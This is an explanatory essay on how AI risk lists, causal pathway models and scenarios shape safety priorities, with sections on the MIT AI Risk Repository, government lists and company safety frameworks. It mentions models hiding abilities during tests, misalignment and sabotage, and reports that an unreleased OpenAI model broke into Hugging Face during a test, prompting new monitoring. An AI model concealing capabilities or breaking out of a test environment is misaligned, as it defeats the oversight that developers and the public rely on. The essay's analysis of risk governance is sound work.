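# How the structure of AI risk lists shapes which safety work gets priority

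## Three ways to set out the risks of AI

A risk enumeration is any document or dataset that sets out the risks of a technology. Many now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments publish them, companies that train AI models include them in their safety policies, and academics collect them in databases such as the MIT AI Risk Repository. They come in three main formats: lists of categories, causal models that trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and scenarios that describe one possible course of events. The same danger can appear in any of the three. It is an open question whether the choice of format changes which risks people study, test for, spend money on and regulate.

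A regulator uses an enumeration to set out what companies must do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires every company that signs the code to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but those enter the assessment only if the company's own search finds them.

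A company uses a list of risks to choose what to test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities, such as helping with CBRN weapons or automating AI research, and on its tendencies, such as hiding its abilities during tests. They give less systematic attention to deployment, meaning who gets access to a model and what it connects to.

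A funder uses a list of AI risks to divide a budget. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 partly to draw public and private money into AI safety research. The resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is strictly speaking a list of research problems, but it was updated to reflect changes in the risks over the previous year.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) observes that existing taxonomies tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators. This makes it harder to test whether lists drive priorities. If a funder already cares most about cyberattacks and writes its list accordingly, a match between the list and the spending is weak evidence that the list influenced the spending.

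### Hazard, event, harm, likelihood and severity

Most of the basic vocabulary comes from international standards on risk management, adopted by both Ziosi and colleagues and Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. An *event* is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A *consequence* is what follows from an event, and *harm* is a damaging consequence, such as injury, death, financial loss or the loss of a right. *Likelihood* here means probability, though statisticians use the word differently, and *severity* is how bad the harm would be. *Risk*, in safety work, combines likelihood and severity. The governments that commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) hoped that a clear understanding of AI's risks would let institutions respond in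 proportion to their likelihood and severity.

The standards also use a broader term, *risk source*, for anything that can give rise to risk, either alone or in combination with other things. Poor data quality and unclear lines of authority are risk sources, although neither is harmful in itself.

Chin applied the scheme to six AI risks. It works well for cyberattacks, where the hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. It works less well for other risks. Carbon emissions from data centres build up over years with no single event. For war following an international AI race, Chin could only write that any event might be the trigger.

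In practice people mix these terms up. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), an opinion piece drawing on a review of AI taxonomies, points to a Microsoft taxonomy that classed "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, and to an academic paper that listed security breaches alongside monetary loss. The confusion matters because a list that gives equal entries to a cause, such as a missing fail-safe, and an effect, such as monetary loss, may include the same accident twice.

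### The formats

A *flat list* names risks, with or without groups, and does not state how one leads to another. If the author sorts the entries into defined groups by a stated rule, the list is a *taxonomy*. There is no agreed rule, and according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), existing frameworks classify risks by source, consequence, the setting in which people use the AI, or the governance the risk requires.

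A *causal pathway model* describes the steps by which a source of risk leads to harm, sometimes with a probability for each step. Two standard kinds in nuclear engineering are fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its root causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial failure to its possible outcomes.

A *scenario* describes one specific course of events that ends in harm or avoids it. The distinction between a scenario and a pathway model is blurry, since a pathway with no branches or probabilities is close to being a scenario. Chin acknowledged that each flowchart in that paper follows one scenario and leaves out other plausible ones.

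### One danger in three versions

One example of an AI risk is that someone steals a powerful model's weights and misuses the model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its capabilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why they are an attractive target. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, as well as algorithmic tricks, and a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all of these. The developer can monitor customers who use the model over the internet and cut them off, but it can't do this to someone running a stolen copy. Besides the weights, the thief would need only the model's architecture, which might be inferable from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750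 words). RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had already leaked permanently.

In a flat list, the danger might look like this:

- Theft of model weights
- AI-enabled cyberattacks
- AI-assisted development of biological weapons
- Failures of critical infrastructure

The list is quick to read, easy to extend, and broad. It includes theft but doesn't show that theft makes the cyberattacks and the weapons more likely. It also leaves unclear whether "AI-enabled cyberattacks" includes attacks with stolen models.

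Where a list puts model theft also depends on its sorting rule. The European Commission's chapter lists "vulnerability to model exfiltration" as a source of risk, in a group of 13 entries on a model's configuration and context, and sets out security duties separately. The attacks a thief might carry out with the model are among the chapter's four specified risks. A taxonomy sorted by impact on the public might have no entry for theft, because theft harms nobody outside the company until someone uses the stolen model.

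As a chain of steps, the danger looks different:

1. Attackers get into the developer's network through an employee's account.
2. They copy the weights to their own machines.
3. They run the model there and train away its refusals.
4. They use it to find flaws in the control software of a power grid.
5. They break in and shut down part of the grid.
6. Hospitals and homes lose power, and people die.

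The chain makes the order of the steps explicit and shows that, on this route, nobody reaches step 4 without steps 1 to 3. It also shows where to intervene. Fewer staff accounts with access to the weights would help at step 1, physical limits on how much data can leave the network at step 2, faster software repairs at step 4 and backup power at step 6. Chin's paper uses pathways in the same way, separating measures upstream of the hazard from measures downstream. An analyst can also assign a probability to each step and calculate the probability of the whole chain, which is impossible with the bare list.

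A list of steps along one path leaves out the risks that lie off it. An adversary can get much of a model's capability without copying any weights, for example by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An adversary can also take the know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which design techniques could leak out of a company, many of them as ordinary as a conversation at a conference. A developer that treated the six steps as the whole problem could guard step 2 very well and still lose most of what it meant to protect.

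The last version is a story (an invented one):

> A systems administrator at an AI company, deep in debt, takes $400,000 to leave a storage server open over a holiday weekend. By Tuesday a criminal group has the weights of the company's newest model. The group needs nine days to remove the model's refusals and another month to find a flaw in control software that three regional power companies share. On a freezing night in January it demands a ransom, gets no reply, and shuts the grid down. At one hospital the backup generators fail after eleven hours. Investigators find the software flaw within a week but do not learn where the attackers' model came from until summer.

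Unlike the other versions, the story includes a motive, a timescale and a coincidence. Much of the damage occurs because shared software, cold weather and weak generators happen to coincide, and emergency planners could learn from that. But the story gives no indication of how likely any of this is, or how often such an attempt would fail at the first step. Each added detail also makes the exact story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. A reader may also come away worried about indebted administrators in particular.

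### How a format could change the work

Many people suspect that lists hide interactions between risks. Several listed risks may share a *common cause*, a single condition that makes all of them more likely. Weak security at an AI company is an obvious candidate, because it exposes both the weights and the know-how, which raises the chance of several kinds of attack. Someone who assesses each entry alone could miss this, and that may be happening in practice. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to judge whether each individual risk is acceptable and often leave out, or leave implicit, how the risks add up. A list can still account for interactions. The European Commission's drafters included "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics that signatories should consider, and they require a judgment on overall risk as well as on each risk.

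A related suspicion is *double counting*, which means counting one possible event, or one unit of expected harm, under two or more headings. The blackout in the story could count as weight theft, a cyberattack and an infrastructure failure. If weights and know-how are separate entries, a single break-in could belong to both, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The European Commission's chapter describes its five broad types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". Overlap matters little in a checklist, where the aim is to forget nothing. It becomes a problem when someone adds up scores across the entries, as in a weighted sum, which is one of the simpler standard methods for reaching an overall judgment.

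Scenarios may draw attention to whatever is vivid. Pownall and Kanayama argue that headlines about superintelligent AI wiping out humanity have drawn attention away from everyday harms such as biased hiring software, but they offer no measurements. Chin observes that people who warn of a sudden AI takeover typically do not spell out the concrete physical steps, so if takeover does get outsized attention, detailed storytelling cannot be the whole reason. The size of the imagined harm may explain much of it. Lists can favor vivid events too. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these may capture the most publicized events rather than the most probable or severe ones.

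For any of this to matter, the format has to reach the work somehow. There are at least four routes.

The most obvious effect of a risk list is on what people notice. A tester working through a list will probably not test for a risk that is missing from it. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that taxonomies reduce blind spots but can also give a misleading sense of completeness. The UN's AI advisory board, quoted by Abercrombie and colleagues, called trying to write a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand".

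Format could also change how likely readers think a risk is. Splitting "cyberattacks" into five kinds might raise the total probability readers assign to them, and a detailed story might make its ending seem more likely.

The way a list divides risks may also affect how funders divide money. A funder facing ten headings may start with a tenth of the budget for each and adjust from there. If so, the decision to put biological and chemical weapons under one heading instead of two gives them a smaller combined share to start with.

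A list can also shape safety work through rules, without any quirk of psychology. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company must follow up each risk it identifies with scenarios, model evaluations, risk modelling, and an estimate of probability and severity. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable tiers of risk. For any other risk, it may use different criteria where tiers do not suit. Moving a danger from the appendix on risk sources to the appendix on specified risks would therefore change what a signatory has to do, regardless of what its staff thought about the danger.

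These routes call for different evidence. Experimenters can present the same dangers in different formats to randomly chosen groups, then compare what each group notices, how likely it thinks the dangers are and how it divides a budget. This is the cleanest test of cause and effect, but the volunteers are rarely regulators or grant-makers with real money at stake. Probability theory can show when adding up separate entries gives the wrong total, but not whether anyone adds them up. The text of the rules establishes what companies must do, and records of their testing can show whether they do it. Surveys of experts, counts of publications and grants, and the experience of fields that ranked their own risks earlier come closer to real decisions, but they make it harder to separate the effect of a format from the priorities of the people who chose it.

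Most real documents also mix formats, so comparing a "list document" with a "scenario document" will rarely isolate the effect of format. Companies that follow the European Commission's chapter compile a list, write scenarios for every risk on it and then model the pathways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, discusses threat modelling, and includes four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, for how AI capabilities might develop by 2030. One of its list entries, loss of control, is defined as a set of scenarios. A better comparison would check whether, within a single document, risks with a worked scenario attract more testing than those with only a heading. This would not work under the European Commission's chapter, where every identified risk gets a scenario, but companies decide how many scenarios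 to write and in how much detail, and those differences could be compared instead.

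## Risk lists in academic repositories and government reports

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks copied from other people's lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team drew 1,725 entries from 74 documents, which they call frameworks, nearly all of them from 2021 or later. The repository is a good place to see what AI risk lists contain. The team also published their rules for compiling it, so readers can see how much a list depends on such rules.

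### Collecting and coding the entries

The team searched academic databases in April 2024 for reviews and classifications of AI risk. This search, citation searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. The team used a machine-learning tool to put the most promising records first, and stopped screening after 7,945, when relevant papers no longer turned up. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and have since added 31 more from recommendations.

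The team included only documents that proposed their own broad classification of AI risks. They excluded work on a single category of risk or a single industry, and anything not in English. The repository would therefore gain an entry from a general framework with one line about biological weapons, but nothing from a hundred papers on AI-designed pathogens.

Researchers then copied each risk as its author had presented it, including both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and a more specific risk of leaking personal data could both become entries. When several frameworks named the same risk, they kept a separate entry for each. Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same danger, although Slattery and colleagues call them "distinct", and nobody has established how many separate dangers there are. A related project gives a rough idea of how much merging might reduce the count.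 Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected risks for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* from model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models. They had 3,588 risks after discarding copied text, and merging similar ones left 2,863, about a fifth fewer.

Coders classified each of the repository's entries under two taxonomies. The Domain Taxonomy sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Causal Taxonomy sorts them by who or what causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and when it occurs. The team built each taxonomy by revising an existing one until the entries fitted. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting taxonomy influences how the risks are viewed. The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks with six areas, none of which covered AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The team had to add a seventh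 domain, on AI system safety, which now holds more entries than any other.

About 13% of entries have no domain and 14% have no causal labels. Some were too vague to code. Others, such as one that read only "governance - regulation", did not describe a risk.

### Why sorting by cause is not a causal model

The Causal Taxonomy labels each entry once for entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Using a language model to write fake news for political gain would be labeled human, intentional and post-deployment. Among entries with causal labels, the cause is an AI system in 42% and human decisions in 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. Most entries (62%) concern risks after deployment, and 13% concern risks before it.

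These labels describe a risk's cause but not what it leads to. When the repository had 65 frameworks, the most common combination was human, intentional and post-deployment, which covered 18% of all risks. Fake news, malware and nerve agents could all fall under it, although they have few steps in common. In the stolen-weights chain from the previous section, every step the attackers take is a deliberate human act, so all of these steps would get the same labels for entity and intent. The coding would not record that each step makes the next one possible, which someone would need to know to interrupt the chain.

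The labels work worst where causes combine. When classifying which entity causes each risk, the coders put 21% of entries under "other". This label covers both ambiguous cases and risks that arise from people and AI systems together, such as a doctor following a wrong AI recommendation without checking it. Slattery and colleagues found that the source frameworks rarely explained such interactions, so the coders had little information for classifying them. This supports the suspicion that lists hide interactions, at least those between humans and AI in the lists the team collected. The repository also does not record interactions between risks.

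### One domain for each entry

Slattery and colleagues point out that many risks belong in more than one domain, but the coders had to put each entry in the single most relevant one. This keeps the arithmetic simple, because no entry counts toward two domains. The same danger can still be counted more than once, because it enters the database at least once for each framework that names it.

The rule also forces some fairly arbitrary choices. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, re-sort the repository's entries into the seven domains, and its labels matched the human coders' 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and AI system safety, and the researchers concluded that these were not necessarily errors. One entry described how AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coders had filed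 it under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o put it under misinformation. Both answers are reasonable, but someone who searched only the repository's misinformation domain would miss the entry.

One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

### What frequency of mention measures

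Slattery and colleagues counted how many frameworks mention each domain at least once:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of frameworks | Share of entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | 19% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | 13% |
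| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | 5% |

No domain in the list ranks above one with more subdomains, so the order isn't simply a ranking of the risks. The pattern is partly expected, because a framework counts as mentioning a domain if it mentions any of its subdomains, and a domain with six has more chances to be counted than a domain with two. The team may also have split the most frequently mentioned topics into more subdomains. The order changes when the subdomains are ranked separately. Unfair discrimination comes first, appearing in 63% of frameworks, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 60%. AI systems pursuing their own goals appear in 49%, even though they belong to the top domain.

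The frameworks are also not independent of one another. The repository includes three taxonomies, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. It also includes two editions of the International AI Safety Report. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists the interim edition among its additions, and the full 2025 edition was added later. Five mentions of a risk in these documents are therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than five mentions by groups that had never read each other's work.

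Very detailed frameworks strongly affect each risk's share of entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 risk categories, or about 18 each, while nine frameworks added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or about 67 each. An author who splits one risk into ten parts can give it ten times as many entries in the database without any new evidence that it is likely or severe.

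The percentages have changed as the repository has grown. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the first version, released in August 2024, attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. The gap has since narrowed from 17 percentage points to 4. AI changed over that period, but adding documents could have narrowed the gap on its own.

Rao and colleagues compared the rankings in an earlier version of the repository with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures. Researchers' lists emphasized governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share involved malicious use and misinformation, which the lists underrepresented. This is good evidence that the risks researchers list most often are not the ones reported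 most often in the news. It is weaker evidence that the lists have the wrong priorities, because catastrophes that have not happened yet are not in the database, and a gradual loss of human agency may never become a news story.

Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure likelihood or severity, and they say the right balance of attention depends on evidence beyond their review. In a later survey, experts rated risks using the 24 subdomains. The researchers' practical advice in the original paper is less careful. They suggest using the taxonomies to help decide how to allocate resources, and they propose that regulators use training requirements for "the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions". That figure is a share of database entries, so it doesn't show regulators how much harm the training might prevent.

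### Three government lists

Lists for governments are much shorter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has sections on eight risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named twelve in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, named 26 in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024 and issued a second version in September 2025. The comparison below uses the count from version 1.0 because the MIT repository includes that version.

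None of these documents creates legal duties. The international report makes no specific policy recommendations, and NIST's profile is voluntary. China's framework is not binding either, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

| List | Sorting rule | Entries | Links between risks | Countermeasures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
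| MIT AI Risk Repository | Subject and, separately, cause | 1,725 | Not recorded | Not paired with risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | How the harm arises | 8 in 3 groups | No separate section | In a separate chapter |
| NIST AI 600-1 | None; alphabetical order | 12 | A few, within entries | Over 200 actions, tagged by risk |
| China's framework, version 1.0 | Flaws in the technology or dangers in its use | 26 in 7 subgroups | A few, within entries | Measures for each subgroup |

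The international report has the clearest rule for sorting risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes its three groups as malicious use, where someone intentionally causes harm with AI; malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment. These groups can overlap. If a criminal uses a model that has escaped its developer's control, the harm involves both malicious use and a malfunction.

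NIST's profile comes closest to a flat list. It lists twelve risks alphabetically, from CBRN information to problems in the "value chain", meaning the data, software and other components that developers get from third parties. NIST says it labels some risks by their outcome, others by the thing at risk, and others by their source. This mixture makes some entries overlap. For example, "confabulation", where a model confidently states something false, overlaps with "information integrity", which includes the spread of false content. In a footnote, NIST shows how organizations could sort the risks into technical failures, misuse and effects on society, with data privacy appearing in all three groups.

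China's framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, so some problems appear twice. Bias is listed as a flaw of models and again as an ethical risk of worsening social discrimination. Data leaks are listed under training data and again under improper use. Version 2.0 adds a third group for risks that result from using AI, such as effects on society and the environment. This group may make those effects easier to find, but they are still consequences of risks in the other groups.

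NIST and TC260 both mention some connections between risks. NIST notes that confabulations can become misinformation, and one of TC260's entries concerns security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products that companies build on it. The second is an example of a common cause, since one flaw could make many products fail. Both documents mention these connections inside entries, so a reader who sees only the headings, or a company that copies only the headings into a spreadsheet, will miss them.

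The lists differ more in how they handle countermeasures. NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses, so one action can address several entries. TC260 follows its list of risks with technical measures for each subgroup, so readers can easily see whether a subgroup has none. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 also gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life cycle. The international report covers risk management in a separate chapter. This suits practices such as monitoring, which can help with many risks, but readers have to match the measures to the eight risks themselves.

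None of this shows how well a measure works, because a tag may point to a strong defence or only to a suggestion that someone write a policy.

Scope decisions also affect which risks appear on a list. NIST included risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems, so its profile has no entry for loss of control. Loss of control has one of the eight sections in the international report, and TC260's first version lists AI becoming uncontrollable in the future under ethical risks. The international report's scope has also changed. The MIT coders found discrimination, privacy and environmental harm in the 2025 edition, but none of these has its own section in the 2026 edition. The change is not evidence that these risks have become less serious.

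### Disinformation in the four lists

Risk lists can put disinformation, meaning false content that someone spreads to deceive, in very different places. The MIT repository lists disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale as a subdomain under malicious actors, while its misinformation domain has a subdomain for falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. The repository therefore separates the two by intent, which is often unknown when a false story starts to spread. The same story can also begin as a model's mistake and continue as propaganda. This division helps explain why misinformation comes last in the table of domains, since the repository counts much of the deliberate kind elsewhere.

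The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar division. It puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, while the Australian government's summary of the report gives misleading information as an example of a malfunction. The report also has a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity. The same fake video of a finance minister might belong in that section if a fraudster made it to sell a bogus investment, but under "influence and manipulation" if a foreign government made it to affect an election.

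NIST's Generative AI Profile groups accidental and deliberate falsehoods under information integrity. Intent matters less there because the concern is whether people can still tell what is true and where content came from. The profile describes a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and investors would have reacted the same way if the image had started as a joke.

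The first version of China's framework covers disinformation in at least three entries. The cyberspace subgroup has one on content safety and another on confusing facts and misleading users. The cognitive subgroup has one on "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news and interference in other countries' affairs. The content safety entry has the same wording as the entry that GPT-4o and the MIT coders disagreed about. So TC260 placed this risk under cyberspace, the MIT coders classified it as discrimination and toxicity, and GPT-4o classified it as misinformation when it repeated the coding.

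These placements could lead to different work. A team that treats false content as a malfunction will probably try to make models more accurate, which does little to stop a propagandist. One that treats it as malicious use may look for the people responsible and close their accounts. NIST's actions on information integrity include tracking the origin of content, which could help in both cases.

However, different headings do not always produce different responses. TC260 recommends research on detecting AI-generated content as a response to cognitive warfare. The international report also discusses detection tools, but under societal resilience, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The documents alone can't show whether the heading changed how much money or effort anyone put into detection.

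Sometimes existing priorities determine what a risk list includes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the profile builds on.

### The case for lists

The MIT repository's purpose is a good answer to some of these criticisms. It was built mainly because people who work on AI risks lack a common vocabulary. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model should not leak its training data, or that a government should not watch its citizens. A company could solve the first problem and do nothing about the second. Subdomains with written definitions make it easier to notice when two people are talking about different things, even if some entries could fit in several subdomains.

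The full set of 24 subdomains also covers more than any single framework. The broadest framework mentions 20 of them, but the average one mentions only 8, so a company that picked a framework at random would probably miss most of the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the full set as a checklist in design reviews and audits, because ruling out an irrelevant item takes only a few minutes, while overlooking a relevant one could do much more harm.

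Lists also make gaps easy to find. Only 7% of frameworks mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Repository co-author Neil Thompson told ITPro that if everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance, people should notice and address it. Finding these gaps in stories or flowcharts would take far longer, because the reader would first have to work out which risks each one covered. A list can prompt someone to investigate whether a neglected risk is of similar importance, though it can't establish that by itself.

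A gap check can also report gaps that do not exist. The MIT coders credited NIST's profile with 10 of the 24 subdomains. Of the 14 marked as missing, the profile does omit multi-agent risks and AI systems pursuing their own goals. But it does address "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", because its entry on information security covers attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use them. The coders probably had to choose one subdomain for the entry and chose cyberattacks. A policymaker who relied on the repository's coverage table could easily conclude that NIST had left out the security of AI systems.

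People use the repository as a shared reference. Its compilers have mapped governance documents to the same domains, and the AI Incident Database uses the taxonomy to classify incidents, which makes it possible to compare predicted risks with reported harms. But versions of the taxonomy differ. The incident database's description still gives 23 subdomains instead of 24. In the published paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the two are swapped on the repository's website, in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Auditors who report that a company has dealt with "risk 4.2" should therefore probably include the risk's name.

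## Risk categories in company safety frameworks and in law

AI companies also publish lists of risks, in documents usually called safety frameworks. These pair each risk with a level of model capability and state what the company will do when a model reaches that level. An entry in the MIT repository, by contrast, does not require anyone to run a test. Other teams at a company may still work on a danger that is missing from its framework, but the framework will have no threshold that delays a release if they find something.

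*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks and includes capability thresholds among their shared elements, though the frameworks differ a lot in their details. Current frameworks include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

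| Company | Main categories | Rule for admitting one | Thresholds | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five criteria | High, Critical | High: security controls and, for the first two categories, safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Company's judgment of where severe risks are most likely to arise | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | An assessment of the remaining risk. At Critical levels, also a safety case and a recommended level of security |
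| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Catastrophic risks the company prioritizes most | A description in words for each | Company plans, listed beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Four criteria | Moderate or lower, High, Critical | High: release only with tested safeguards. Critical: further development only if the risk is acceptable |

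Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI's criteria are the most explicit. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal pathway to severe harm, and measurable, so that tests can track it. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

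Meta uses nearly the same criteria, but instead of a separate criterion for measurability, it asks for scenarios that it can simulate. OpenAI credits an earlier version of Meta's framework as an influence, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. The same is true of the related documents in the MIT repository.

The measurability criterion can exclude very large risks. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. A nuclear weapon would easily meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, also make success difficult.

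Measurement concerns also affect which tests a company runs within a category. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but its evaluations currently focus on AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. A reader who sees only the category headings would overestimate how much of each category the companies test.

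### When a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as an experiment in a biology laboratory. Some of the tests follow a causal pathway, even though the risk category they belong to is an entry on a list. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent.

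A model at the High level for cybersecurity can, for example, automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. At the Critical level, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

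The Critical threshold first became relevant on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model the Critical rating, and the company initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

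This is the best example of a category triggering work, but the category wasn't the only cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events. A company with no cybersecurity category might well have added monitoring after such a break-in, especially since nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Still, the timing suggests that the threshold mattered. According to Constantin, the new monitoring has covered all of Astra's tool use since August 7, the day OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

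Besides applying the rule, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, which it believed no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The category in which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a danger partly determines which safeguards the company must apply, including whether it must guard against the model itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. At the High level, the biological category requires protection against malicious users, and the self-improvement category requires only security controls. OpenAI does list a misalignment report as a "potential response" for a model that reaches High in any category, but that listing appears under long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories.

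The number of levels matters too. The first version of OpenAI's framework had Low and Medium levels, which the company removed in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, argued that the removed levels had helped people judge how dangerous different models were. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It wrote one level each for CBRN and misalignment, but none for cyber or manipulation.

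Competitors' behavior can also weaken the measures that a risk category triggers. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, although it must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it judges the risk that its own model adds. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a stricter commitment in the company's original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

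### Starting from a capability or from an outcome

OpenAI starts from an area of capability and asks what severe harm it could enable. Google DeepMind also sets its thresholds on capabilities, but it first identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Anthropic's thresholds are mostly based on capabilities too, but its sabotage threshold also depends on how a system is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

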